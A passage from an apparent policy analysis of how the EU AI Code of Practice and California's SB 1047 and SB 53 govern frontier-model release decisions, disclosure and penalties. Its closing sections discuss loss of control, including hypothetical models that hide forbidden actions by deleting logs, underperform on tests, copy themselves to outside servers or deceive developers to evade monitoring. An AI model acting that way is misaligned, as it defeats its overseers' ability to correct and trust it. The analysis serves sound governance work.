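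A company that meets these conditions doesn't have to bring in outside evaluators for that risk or publish a summary of the Model Report for a similarly safe model. It can also skip the six-monthly updates if the model is similarly safe on every risk the company has identified. It still has to determine that the risks are acceptable, for which it can reuse earlier work that is still valid, and explain in the Model Report why the exemption applies. If OpenAI today treated a model above the compute threshold as it treated GPT-4.1, it would still have to send the AI Office a report, although the public might not see one.

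A reference model is normally one that has been through the full process and whose report the AI Office has received. But a model released before the Code's publication on July 10, 2025 can also serve, if the company knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. This exception made o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro eligible, whose makers had judged them entirely by their own rules. It matters less with every release, because a new flagship model will far outscore any model from mid-2025 and so can't use one as its reference.

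A bigger weakness could be that small increases in capability add up. The Code lets a company disregard minor increases over the reference model. Once a model has been assessed and accepted, it can apparently become the reference for the next one, even if it relied on the exemption itself. Over five successive models, each slightly more capable than the last, capability could increase noticeably without an outside evaluator testing any model after the first. At every step, the company would have to be sure that the risk had not materially increased, and allow a wide enough safety margin for measurement error. If a reference model loses its status, the company has six months to find another or complete the assessments it skipped.

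### The dispute over criteria that developers write themselves

The chairs and vice-chairs called their chapter "the best framework of its kind in the world" and a possible starting point for global standards, but also acknowledged difficult trade-offs and legal constraints. Papadatos, like CSET, welcomed the duty to set criteria in advance. He would have preferred regulators to set the limits, as aviation authorities do, but thought the science of AI risk management was too young for anyone to define them for every risk. On this view, the Code is a way to collect written reasons that someone could later use to derive a common standard.

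The Code can be criticized for letting each company judge its own models by its own criteria. Companies also helped shape the rules. The drafters circulated the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* for a last round of comments through a survey, working-group meetings and workshops with providers. Civil society groups and independent experts also took part, and wide consultation doesn't show that the companies got what they wanted. But the final text lets companies decide how much risk to accept, which is the choice that matters most to a release decision.

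Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that the problem is not limited to the thresholds. A safety assessment contains dozens of value judgments that look like technical details, and the Code leaves companies to decide which are worth disclosing. For example, when GPT-6 Astra refused a dangerous task during capability testing, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, assuming the model could have done the task. OpenAI preferred to overestimate the model's abilities rather than miss one. The choice is defensible and OpenAI disclosed it, but the system card did not identify it as a choice about which error to prefer.

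Martino Lena gives two further examples. OpenAI released Astra although the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor, and relied on its alignment as the main safeguard. Anthropic did not give the UK's AI Security Institute access to Mythos 5.1 before release, and a few days later committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company. Martino Lena thinks a general instruction to disclose acceptance criteria does not cover any of these decisions, and proposes that the AI Office maintain a public list of the points at which companies have to make such judgments. Companies would then report what they decided at each point, and the AI Office could compare their decisions.

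The Code covers these cases more fully than the objection implies. A signatory must tell the AI Office how it scored its evaluations, which would include how it treated refusals. One of the drafters' examples of information a Model Report should contain is that a model's reasoning has become less legible to humans. A company must also explain why it chose its outside evaluators, but not why it left others out, so Anthropic's decision about the British institute could go unexplained. Much of the objection still stands, because the AI Office will find these decisions scattered through long technical reports, in whatever form each company prefers, and the public may not find them at all.

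Research on one of the compulsory risks supports a similar conclusion. In GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* (October 2026), specialists in AI safety, governance and biosecurity found that companies' biological evaluations were difficult to compare because their methods, baselines and reporting formats differed. They also found that companies gave less consistent attention to arrangements such as trusted access programs, which may materially change a model's biological risk. Their nine recommendations include a standard format for reporting how much a model helps people with biological tasks, and a named response for each capability threshold. The Code already requires an outline of the safeguards for each tier, so the recommendation for named responses suggests that these outlines are not specific enough.

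A company's criteria can be challenged, so these criticisms are not decisive. Under Measure 4.1 a signatory must justify how its criteria ensure that the risks are acceptable, and the tiers must be "appropriate", which the drafters define as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk. Martino Lena concedes that the Code demands this justification, but notes that companies have discretion over how much to justify and what counts as adequate. The AI Office doesn't have to accept a company's justification. Since August 2, 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, run its own evaluations, require a company to add safeguards or recall a model, and impose fines. Because adherence to the Code is not conclusive, the Commission could find that a company had failed to mitigate a risk under Article 55 even though the model passed the company's own test.

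Suppose a signatory set its next cyberattack tier at the ability to shut down a whole country's power grid without human help. The tier would meet the formal conditions because it describes a capability, it is measurable in principle, and no current model has reached it. The AI Office could still object that a model well below that level might cause enormous damage, so the tier can't ensure an acceptable risk. The objection would probably succeed against a tier this extreme.

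Most disputes would be less clear-cut. The drafters' glossary does not define "acceptable", and its definition of acceptance criteria is circular, since it describes them as the criteria signatories use to decide whether risks are acceptable. If one company tolerates a risk it calls "low" and another insists on "very low", the AI Office has no official figure to settle the matter. Its best option may be to compare companies. The Office holds every signatory's unredacted framework, and the Code commits each signatory to a "state-of-the-art" framework, so the Office can ask a company why its limit is looser than its competitors'. This would work much better if the companies measured the same things in the same way, which is why the findings on biological risk matter for the Code as a whole.

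The AI Office also has to know whether a company's evidence is correct. In a November 2026 open letter, three civil society groups complained that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, and called for the EU to build the capacity to verify them, including figures on computing power and test results (summarized in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). When the chairs finished the Code, they wanted the AI Office's safety unit to have 100 people, recruited at much higher pay than the Commission usually offers, because without them Europe would have few staff able to tell whether a well-written justification is sound.

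## California's SB 53 of September 2025: disclosure without a required finding

The EU Code prohibits signatories from releasing a model whose risks they find unacceptable, but companies can decline to sign. A year before the Code appeared, California's legislature passed a bill with a comparable prohibition that would have bound every developer of a large enough model, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. SB 53, which he signed a year after the veto, requires developers to disclose how they handle catastrophic risk but does not include the prohibition.

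### The bar on release in SB 1047

Senator Scott Wiener wrote the earlier bill, Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), which passed both houses in late August 2024. Section 22603(c) of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) prohibited a developer from releasing a covered model "if there is an unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a "critical harm". The same ban applied to the developer's own use of the model, except for training, testing or legal compliance.

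Critical harms included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They also included harm on that scale caused by a model that acted with limited human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it.

SB 1047's bar on release depended on risk, so a dangerous capability would not have triggered it automatically. If a model could guide a novice through making a nerve agent, but its safeguards made it very unlikely that anyone would get that help, the developer could have argued that the remaining risk was reasonable and released the model. Some later accounts miss this distinction. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the second bill, states that SB 1047 would also have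 prohibited any model that "could enable critical harm". SB 1047 contained no such rule, which would have kept the nerve agent model off the market despite its safeguards.

The bill did not define "unreasonable risk". The developer would have judged the risk first, and the Attorney General could then have challenged that judgment in court. In deciding whether a developer had met the bill's related duties of reasonable care, a court could have considered how its safety protocol compared with those of companies with similarly powerful models, and how rigorously it had investigated the risk.

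SB 1047 would also have required a company's chief technology officer, or a more senior officer, to send the Attorney General a signed statement of compliance within 30 days of a model's release. The statement would have had to assess the harms the model might cause and the risk that the company's safety protocol would fail to prevent them. Because the bill prohibited releasing a model with an unreasonable risk, an officer who signed the statement would in effect have vouched that the risk was reasonable.

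Legislators had considered a more explicit finding. The bill had at first "required" a developer to determine whether it could make a "positive safety determination" about a model. An April draft, the California Legislature's *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024), would instead "authorize" the developer to do so. The version they passed in August dropped this determination and relied on the bar.

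The Attorney General could have asked a court for an injunction, damages and civil penalties. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30 percent for a repeat violation. The bill would have covered a newly trained model only if that computing power cost more than $100 million, so the maximum for a first violation would have been at least $10 million.

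### From the veto to "trust but verify"

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system, whether or not anyone used it in a high-risk setting. He did not object specifically to the bar on release. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but wanted rules based on "empirical evidence and science".

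Governor Newsom's objection about size can't fully explain why he accepted SB 53, which has the same computing threshold as SB 1047 and places most of its duties only on companies with high revenue. A better explanation is that SB 53 requires much less of the companies it covers. The San Francisco Public Press reported that 165 companies and organizations had registered opposition to SB 1047.

After the veto, Newsom asked three academics to lead a working group on frontier models: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice then heading the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) in June and summed up its principles as "trust but verify". The state would rely on companies to manage the risks, because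 they know most about their own models, but would require them to disclose enough for others to check. The group compared AI developers with tobacco companies, which had concealed what they knew about smoking and lung cancer.

The group also saw value in disclosing safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a given use. It wrote, in a passage the Assembly committee quoted, that these would clarify how developers "justify decisions around model safety". Requiring developers to publish safety cases would come close to requiring a reasoned verdict on release, but the legislature did not include such a requirement in SB 53.

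In July 2025 Wiener turned his existing bill, SB 53, into a transparency bill (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). An Assembly committee then added third-party audits. Its chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said developers would be "defining their own safety protocols" and publishing them, "and then they will have to follow them" (Bloomberg Law, *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition*, 2025).

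The audits were dropped in the final weeks of negotiation. The Assembly passed the bill by 57 votes to 7 on September 12, and the Senate passed it by 29 to 8 the next day. Newsom signed it on September 29, exactly a year after his veto. The California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) quotes the leaders of the working group as saying that the law "moves us towards" the principles in their report, which is consistent with the law adopting only some of their recommendations.

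### Which companies and models the law covers

SB 53 defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a developer trains a model further by rewarding good results. A model that took 5 × 10^25 operations in its first training run and 6 × 10^25 in reinforcement learning would qualify, even though neither stage exceeded 10^26 alone.

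This definition removes some of the discretion companies had under their own rules. In April 2025, OpenAI skipped a safety report for GPT-4.1, saying that it was not a frontier model. Under SB 53, the amount of computation determines whether a new model counts as a frontier model.

Most of the duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", a company that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. The San Francisco Public Press counted five when Newsom signed the law: Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must publish a short report with each release. The report must give the release date, the languages the model supports, its intended uses and similar facts, but it need not mention risk.

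Trade groups including the California Chamber of Commerce objected to the revenue test in a joint letter. They cited DeepSeek as evidence that small companies can build influential and potentially risky models, and noted that Newsom's own working group had cautioned against thresholds based on a developer's size. The legislature conceded in its findings that smaller companies might pose significant catastrophic risk in the future. It told the state's Department of Technology to recommend updated definitions every year from 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them.

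### What the framework must describe

Section 22757.12(a) requires each large developer to write, publish and comply with a framework for catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of a listed kind. The listed kinds include expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and serious crimes that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, and a model's escape from the control of its developer or user.

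The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten matters. Four of them bear directly on a release:

- the thresholds it uses to identify capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and how it assesses models against them
- the safeguards it applies in response to those assessments
- its review of the assessments, and of whether the safeguards are adequate, "as part of the decision to deploy" a model or to use it extensively inside the company
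- its use of third parties to assess risks and safeguards

The other six are how the developer draws on national and international standards and industry best practice; when it updates the framework; how it protects unreleased models' weights (the numbers that encode what a model has learned) from theft; how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents; how it governs all this internally; and how it manages risks from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

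Paragraph (a)(4), on deployment decisions, comes closest to requiring a finding. It presupposes that someone at the company considers whether a model's safeguards are adequate before deciding whether to deploy it, but the developer only has to describe how it approaches this review. The developer could write that the chief executive reads a summary of the test results and then decides, without saying what result would lead to a refusal. The paragraph on thresholds doesn't require that either, because its thresholds identify dangerous capabilities and need not specify how much risk the company will accept once a model has them.

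The Assembly committee's staff made the same point in general terms, writing that the bill does not "prescribe any particular standards" and requires developers only to explain "whether and how" they deal with catastrophic risks. On that reading, a company that never used outside testers could comply with the paragraph on third parties by disclosing that fact. The EU Code, by contrast, normally requires independent evaluators.

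SB 1047 would have required a developer's safety protocol to state its requirements objectively and in enough detail for a third party to easily tell whether the developer had followed them. SB 53 has no equivalent, so developers have more room to write promises that nobody can test.

### What a developer must disclose, and to whom

A large developer that deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model must publish a transparency report by the day of deployment. Under paragraph (c)(2), the report must summarize the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the extent to which third-party evaluators took part, and the other steps the developer took to fulfill its framework for that model.

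Paragraph (c)(3) lets a company include this information in a larger document, such as a system card. Developers that already published system cards therefore didn't need a new kind of document, but each card had to cover the required topics. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes much of the law as codifying "practices that major companies already claim to follow".

SB 53 changed deadlines more. Under the law, deploying a model means making it available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. In March 2025, Google released an "experimental" version of Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks before its model card. A company that did the same today with a model above the threshold would have to argue that the public release was mainly for evaluation, which would be hard to defend if people were using the model for ordinary work.

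The list in (c)(2) doesn't include a conclusion that the model is safe enough to release. The report may still have to include one, but only if the developer's framework calls for it. For example, if a framework requires an internal committee to find safeguards sufficient before a release, that finding is a step taken to fulfill the framework, so the report has to summarize it.

The law also covers models that a company has not yet released. Under subdivision (d), a large developer must send Cal OES, the state's Office of Emergency Services, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets and communicates to the office. California might therefore learn of a danger months before the EU's AI Office does. The public can't obtain these confidential summaries through a records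 request. The trade groups still argued that quarterly reports were unnecessary, and that criminals or foreign adversaries might steal them from the state.

Subdivision (f) lets developers redact published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the kind of material removed and explain why, as far as they can without defeating the purpose of the redaction, and keep the unredacted text for five years. SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General see the unredacted safety protocol on request, but SB 53 does not include that right. A developer could therefore set a precise criterion for biological weapons, redact the number for legitimate public safety reasons, and be the only party able to tell whether a model had passed.

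SB 53 still gives the public more information than the EU Code does. California requires developers to publish their frameworks, whereas the Code requires them to have frameworks and model cards "but not publish them in full", as Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* pointed out. The EU's AI Office, however, receives a fuller justification than SB 53 requires.

### No required finding and no bar on release

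The enacted text does not require a developer to find that a risk is acceptable, reasonable or low, and it does not prohibit the release of a dangerous model. The chapter's only condition at the time of release is that the developer must have published the transparency report by then. A developer could publish a report showing that a model could help a novice build a biological weapon and that its safeguards failed half the time, then release the model the same day without breaching any disclosure duty.

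The legislature seems to have understood this. It wrote in its findings that it intended to create more transparency, but that safety would also depend on developers "taking due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks. It expected such care but did not require it. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, confirmed that, as of mid-November 2026, no California law "sets a substantive standard a frontier model must meet before release."

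Under SB 53, a large developer may have to pay up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish or send a required document, fails to report a critical safety incident, makes a prohibited false statement or fails to comply with its own framework. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty. Releasing a model that causes a catastrophe is not one of these violations, but the victims could still sue under other laws because SB 53 leaves existing rights and remedies in place.

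SB 53 fines a company up to $1 million for failing to publish, report, tell the truth or follow its framework, whether or not anyone dies. The San Francisco Public Press therefore misdescribed the penalty when it calculated that a maximum fine for an event that injures or kills 50 people comes to $20,000 per life. But the actual penalty is hardly more reassuring, since a developer that disclosed everything and followed a lenient framework would owe the state nothing under SB 53 even after a disaster.

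### How a developer's own rules become binding

SB 53 can still bar a release if the developer's own framework does. A large developer must "comply with" the framework it publishes, and the Attorney General can seek a penalty if it doesn't. For example, if a company's SB 53 framework includes a rule like OpenAI's against deploying a High-capability model without sufficient safeguards, the company breaks California law by deploying one without them.

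How strongly a framework binds a company depends on its wording. The Attorney General can check compliance with a promise such as "We will not deploy a model that scores above 60 percent on this test without safeguard X." Google DeepMind's wording of February 2025 is harder to enforce in this way because it made a pause only one option, so releasing the model is consistent with it. The duty to comply could therefore discourage precise promises, because they expose a company to more legal risk than vague ones, even though they are more useful to everyone else.

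A company can also put its more demanding promises in a separate document, and SB 53 doesn't make clear whether it would cover that document too. Anthropic, for example, would presumably argue that the law covers only the framework it wrote for the European and Californian rules, not its Responsible Scaling Policy. The Attorney General might reply that both documents fit the statutory definition: "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks".

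Developers can also change their frameworks, which the law requires them to review at least once a year. A developer that makes a material change must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but it doesn't need approval. Suppose a company's framework rules out releasing a model that scores above 60 percent on a given test, and a new model scores 65. The company could raise the limit to 70, release the model the next day and publish its reasons three weeks later.

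Whether this would be lawful is debatable. The law requires a developer to publish and comply with its framework, so the Attorney General could argue that the published limit of 60 binds the company until it publishes the new one. The company could answer that the legislature deliberately allowed 30 days. Signatories of the EU Code have less room to do this because their framework must be in place two weeks before a release.

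Having to publish a justification still constrains companies, at least those that care about their reputation. A company that dropped a commitment from its framework, as Anthropic did with its promise on ASL-4, would now have to publicly disclose and explain the change.

Anthropic supported the bill partly because it would make voluntary practices harder to abandon. In a letter that the Assembly committee reproduced, the company argued that without the law, developers of increasingly powerful models could face "growing incentives to dial back" their safety and disclosure programs to compete. The law does stop a company from abandoning its framework or ceasing to disclose its assessments, but a company under competitive pressure can still lower its standards, as long as it does so publicly and still covers the ten matters.

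### When a verdict is false or misleading

SB 53 also affects the conclusions about risk that developers publish voluntarily. Under subdivision (e), no frontier developer may make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not make such statements about whether they have implemented and complied with their frameworks. "The risk of catastrophic harm is low" is a statement about catastrophic risk, so a company that publishes it in a system card must be able to justify it.

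The law makes an exception for a company's statement if it was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. If a system card rated a model's biological risk as low on the same day that the head of safety signed an internal assessment rating it high, the company could not claim good faith. Suppose instead that everyone involved sincerely believed the low rating, but had based it on a test with a broken scoring program and ignored a tester who told them about the fault. They might have acted in good faith, but a court could find the statement unreasonable.

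Disputes over judgment would be much harder for the Attorney General to win. In the dispute over whether AI had doubled the pace of Anthropic's research, for example, METR's main estimate was close to the limit but below it, which gives the company a reasonable basis for its conclusion. A rating such as "low" is even harder to prove false if the company has never defined it.

The clause is stronger against misstatements of fact. Anthropic published Apollo Research's advice against deploying an early version of Claude Opus 4. If a developer received similar advice but wrote only that "outside experts tested the model", it might be making a misleading statement about how it manages risk.

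The clause might therefore discourage companies from stating conclusions about risk. SB 53 doesn't require a conclusion, and a company that publishes its test results without one makes fewer statements that could turn out to be false. Companies have other reasons to give a conclusion, including customers who want reassurance and, for signatories of the EU Code, the duty to justify their acceptance of the risk to the AI Office. They might word their public conclusions more carefully instead of leaving them out.

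SB 53's ban on false statements about catastrophic risk also applies to smaller frontier developers, but its penalties section covers only large ones. A smaller developer that lied about such a risk would be breaking the law without risking the $1 million penalty, although other laws against deception might apply.

The Attorney General would often learn that a verdict was false only from someone inside the company. SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against certain whistleblowers, namely employees responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents. The protection applies if they have reasonable cause to believe that the information they report shows a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. These employees are likely to include the people who write the assessments behind a verdict.

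The San Francisco Public Press reported in December 2025 that late amendments had excluded contractors and most other employees from whistleblower protection, and that, outside the catastrophic cases, protection applied only once harm had occurred. The law does exclude these workers, which could matter because a contractor who tests a model may know that a published result is wrong. But the claim about harm doesn't match the statute, which protects a covered employee who reports a false statement or a breach of the framework before anyone gets hurt. Other employees who report violations of SB 53 keep California's general whistleblower protections.

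### Whether disclosure is enough

The most detailed defense of California's approach is the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), which describes an "evidence dilemma". Legislators who act before they understand a fast-changing technology may lock in rules that don't work, but waiting may expose society to serious harm. Mandatory disclosure is supposed to ease this dilemma by giving legislators information about risks and safeguards that they can use to write better rules later.

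On this argument, requiring developers to find their risks acceptable would have been premature in 2025, because neither they nor the state knew how to measure the risks well. John Bailey reaches a similar view in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a center-right think tank. He calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up.

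The argument is persuasive about the order of steps, but it weakens as evidence accumulates. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues report that risks that had been hypothetical became documented concerns in the year after SB 53 passed, when models exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorized access to outside databases. They accept that SB 53 should not be the "final chapter" and that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models.

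In SB 53's findings, the legislature called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting", but it set no common tests, scales or formats, so the mandatory reports may be as hard to compare as the voluntary ones were.

Critics doubt that the state can do the verifying. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues write that the approach "empowers government bodies to verify industry claims", but SB 53 gives those bodies few means of doing so. Cal OES receives summaries and incident reports, and the Attorney General can sue. The law gives neither of them the power to test a model or order an outside audit. The San Francisco Public Press asked in September 2025 whether the law amounted to "trust but verify" or "just 'trust'", and it documented how much the bill had lost in its final weeks. Set beside SB 1047, the changes look like this:

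| | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53 in July 2025 | SB 53 as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue test for the main duties | None | Over $100 million | Over $500 million |
| Independent audits | Every year from 2026 | From 2030 | None |
| Assessments of risk from internal use | Signed statement to the Attorney General | Public | Confidential summaries to Cal OES |
| Highest civil penalty | 10 percent of the cost of training computation, then 30 percent | $10 million | $1 million per violation |

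Legislators also narrowed the duty to report stolen model weights to cases where someone is hurt or killed. Wiener's office told the newspaper that the amendments came from discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics, but would not say who had asked for which change. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, which had supported an early draft, said that if this were the only AI safety law California ever passed, it would be "nowhere near good enough".

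Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, defended the bill as "evidence-generating policy" that would help the state aim later rules at the right harms. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, another sponsor, defended the narrower whistleblower rules as a balance between protecting the public and protecting trade secrets. Wiener told a colleague who worried about innovation that the bill was "very light touch", and that a serious accident with no law in place would provoke a much harsher reaction. Alexandra Tsalidis of the Future of Life Institute argued that even a small fine can matter, because with no financial penalty companies would have "absolutely no reason to comply".

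These are good reasons to prefer SB 53 to no law, which may have been the realistic alternative after the veto of SB 1047. They are less convincing as reasons to drop the audits. An audit would have checked whether developers were following the rules they had written for themselves, and following those rules is the one duty in SB 53 that can stop a release. An audit would not have imposed any standard of acceptable risk or required developers to publish trade secrets. A year later, Newsom signed laws on third-party AI auditors (StateScoop, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, 2026), but those laws don't require any developer to undergo an audit.

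## Whether a verdict must address loss of control and misalignment

A company that signs the EU Code must decide whether the risk of people losing control of its model is acceptable, but it doesn't have to set any limit on misalignment. SB 53 counts a model's escape from control as a catastrophic risk only if it could kill or injure many people or cause enormous damage, and it doesn't mention misalignment. Under both sets of rules, developers may have to disclose evidence about how a model tends to behave. The criteria each developer writes largely determine whether that evidence could stop a release.

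### Loss of control and misalignment in the EU Code

Appendix 1.4 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* defines loss of control as the risk of "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Loss of control is one of the four compulsory risks, so a signatory must assess it and set risk tiers for it even if the signatory's own analysis found no cause for concern.

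The Code's definition of loss of control is broad. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes it alongside the International AI Safety Report's definition, which covers only systems that nobody controls any longer, with "no clear path" to regaining control. An agent that ignored one stop command in fifty but obeyed when its operator repeated the command would fit the Code's definition, because the operator couldn't reliably shut it down, but not the report's. A signatory whose only tier for this risk covered models that could permanently escape control would be assessing a smaller risk than the Code describes.

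The drafters named misalignment as a possible cause of loss of control, along with self-replication, deception and several others. It is also the first of ten propensities listed in Appendix 1.3.2, which signatories use to identify risks. But Measure 4.1 requires companies to define tiers "in terms of model capabilities", and adds only that tiers "may additionally incorporate model propensities". On the plain wording, a company can set its tiers for loss of control entirely by whether a model could evade its operators. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) similarly describes the test as using "risk tiers linked to model capabilities" and a safety margin.

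Official guidance on AI agents doesn't settle whether a verdict must address loss of control and misalignment. The European Commission lists provisions of the Code that bear on a model's autonomy and its use as an agent, such as those on long-term planning, access to tools and human oversight, but none from the appendix on propensities. The Commission offers the list only as examples and calls its thinking on agents preliminary, so little can be inferred from the omission.

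### The case for a stricter reading

A regulator could argue that companies may not simply set propensity aside. When deciding whether a risk is acceptable, a signatory must consider at least the information it gathered while identifying and analyzing risks. That information should include propensities because, as CSET notes, providers have to examine sources of risk beyond a model's capabilities. The safety margin must also allow for uncertainty about the sources of risk, including misalignment.

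The duty to estimate the probability of harm supports the same argument. The probability of misuse depends partly on how many people want to misuse the model, while the probability of loss of control depends partly on what the model tends to do. If two models are equally good at evading monitors, but one tries to in a tenth of its runs and the other never does, a company that gave both the same probability of loss of control would be estimating poorly.

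Signatories also accept, in recital (i), that "purposive interpretation focused on systemic risk assessment and mitigation is particularly important". The European Commission applied this method to another part of the Code in its October report on responsibility for risk. It considered the wording, the surrounding text, the purpose and *effet utile*, the principle that a provision should have practical effect. If companies could collect evidence of misalignment and then ignore it, much of that work would have no practical effect.

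But "may" is hard to read as "must", particularly when the drafters put a compulsory element and an optional one in the same sentence. A company can also consider evidence and find that something else outweighs it. For example, a model's tendency to break rules might not make the risk unacceptable if the model clearly lacks the skill to get around its operators.

The stricter reading is therefore persuasive in requiring a signatory that knows of misaligned behavior to address it in its reasoning, but the signatory need not name a level of misalignment at which it would stop. This freedom matters less as models improve, because a company must still justify how its criteria ensure that the risk is acceptable. Once a model can evade its operators, the company can no longer rely on the model's inability to do so.

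### Evading control under SB 53

California's SB 53 lists a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" among the three kinds of incident that can make a risk catastrophic, provided the risk also meets the law's threshold for casualties or property damage. Suppose a model could copy itself to a rented server and keep running there, but the worst foreseeable harm was a large bill. The company would have lost the ability to shut it down, which is loss of control as the Code defines it, but SB 53 would not treat this as a catastrophic risk.

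Paragraph (a)(2) requires a developer's framework to describe its thresholds for identifying "capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk". Paragraph (a)(10) comes closer to misalignment, requiring the framework to cover risks from the company's internal use of its models, "including risks resulting from a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms". A developer must therefore address models that get around oversight, but it could write only about their ability to do so, or about the security of its own computers.

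The law deals with a model's actual behavior most directly in its definition of a critical safety incident. One kind of incident occurs when a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. The developer must report this to Cal OES within 15 days, even if nobody was hurt. But the definition excludes behavior in an evaluation designed to elicit it. Without this exclusion, companies would have a reason not to look for deception, but it also means that much of the evidence they find before a release will not count as an incident.

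Courts must construe SB 53 liberally to achieve its purposes. That rule could help the Attorney General argue that a framework with thresholds only for weapons and hacking is incomplete, because the statute also lists evading control. It would help much less in arguing that a developer must reach a verdict on loss of control, because the legislature's stated purpose was to create more transparency.

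### One release under both sets of rules

Suppose a company subject to both sets of rules has finished a new model that scores 62 out of 100 on a test of autonomy. The company's tier for loss of control starts at 80, the score at which it thinks a model might be able to work around its operators. If the company adds a safety margin of 15 points, it treats the score as 77, and the model stays below the tier. A margin of 18 or more would put the model in the tier.

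The company also audits 5,000 runs in which the model worked as an agent. In 20 of them, or 0.4 percent, the model did something its instructions forbade and hid it, for example by deleting a log entry. At that rate, a million customer runs a day would include 4,000 such cases. The company's framework contains no criterion for rule-breaking.

Under the Code, the 0.4 percent could still change the verdict through the safety margin. A model that conceals what it does may have held back on the autonomy test, so its score of 62 may understate its ability. The 20 runs might also show that the model can get past some of the company's controls, and the margin has to allow for safeguards that a model might subvert. If these doubts justify three more points, the model reaches the tier.

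The Code contains no formula for converting a rate of rule-breaking into points, so the company must judge this itself. Martino Lena complains that companies don't have to disclose that such decisions are judgment calls. The safety margin is partly an exception, because companies must give its details in the Model Report.

Even in the tier, the model might be acceptable if its safeguards were good enough. But the company would then have to rely on something like its monitoring or the model's good behavior, and the 20 concealed violations would be evidence against relying on either.

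The company must send the AI Office all evaluation results that are relevant to understanding the risk, so the 0.4 percent belongs in the Model Report. The report must also describe the model's propensities in general terms. If the company sent only the minimum of five randomly chosen runs from the audit, there would be about a 2 percent chance that any of them contained a violation. The AI Office would need about 750 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing one. However, the company must also provide any transcripts that materially inform the understanding of a risk, and those of the 20 violations should qualify.

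The figure could reach the AI Office after the release, because the Code can allow a company to submit its justification first and most of its test results up to 15 business days later. If the justification relied entirely on the score of 62, the public could be using the model for three weeks before the Office learned of the audit. The public might never learn of it, because the published summary needs only a high-level description of the results, and the company might write only that the model remains below its threshold for loss of control.

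SB 53 doesn't require a safety margin, so at 62 the model would be below the tier in California unless the company's framework promised a margin, which the company would then have to apply. The law doesn't require a verdict either, so there is no required verdict that the 0.4 percent could change.

Whether the public would see the figure depends on why the company ran the audit. In its transparency report, the company must summarize the catastrophic risk assessments it carried out under its framework and their results. If the audit was one of those assessments, the company must include it, but might write "rare violations of instructions" and leave out the number. If the audit was ordinary product testing, the company could argue that it doesn't have to mention the audit. Even then, it could not safely claim publicly to have found no sign of the model evading its controls, because that might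 be a materially false statement about catastrophic risk.

The company might have to tell Cal OES more. If the 5,000 runs were its own internal work and it assessed their catastrophic risk, it would have to send the office a confidential summary of that assessment. It might also have to report some of the 20 violations as critical safety incidents, if the model deceived the company to get around its monitoring in a way that demonstrated a materially greater catastrophic risk. It would not have to report them as incidents if they occurred in a test designed to provoke deception.

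### The same release with a limit on rule-breaking

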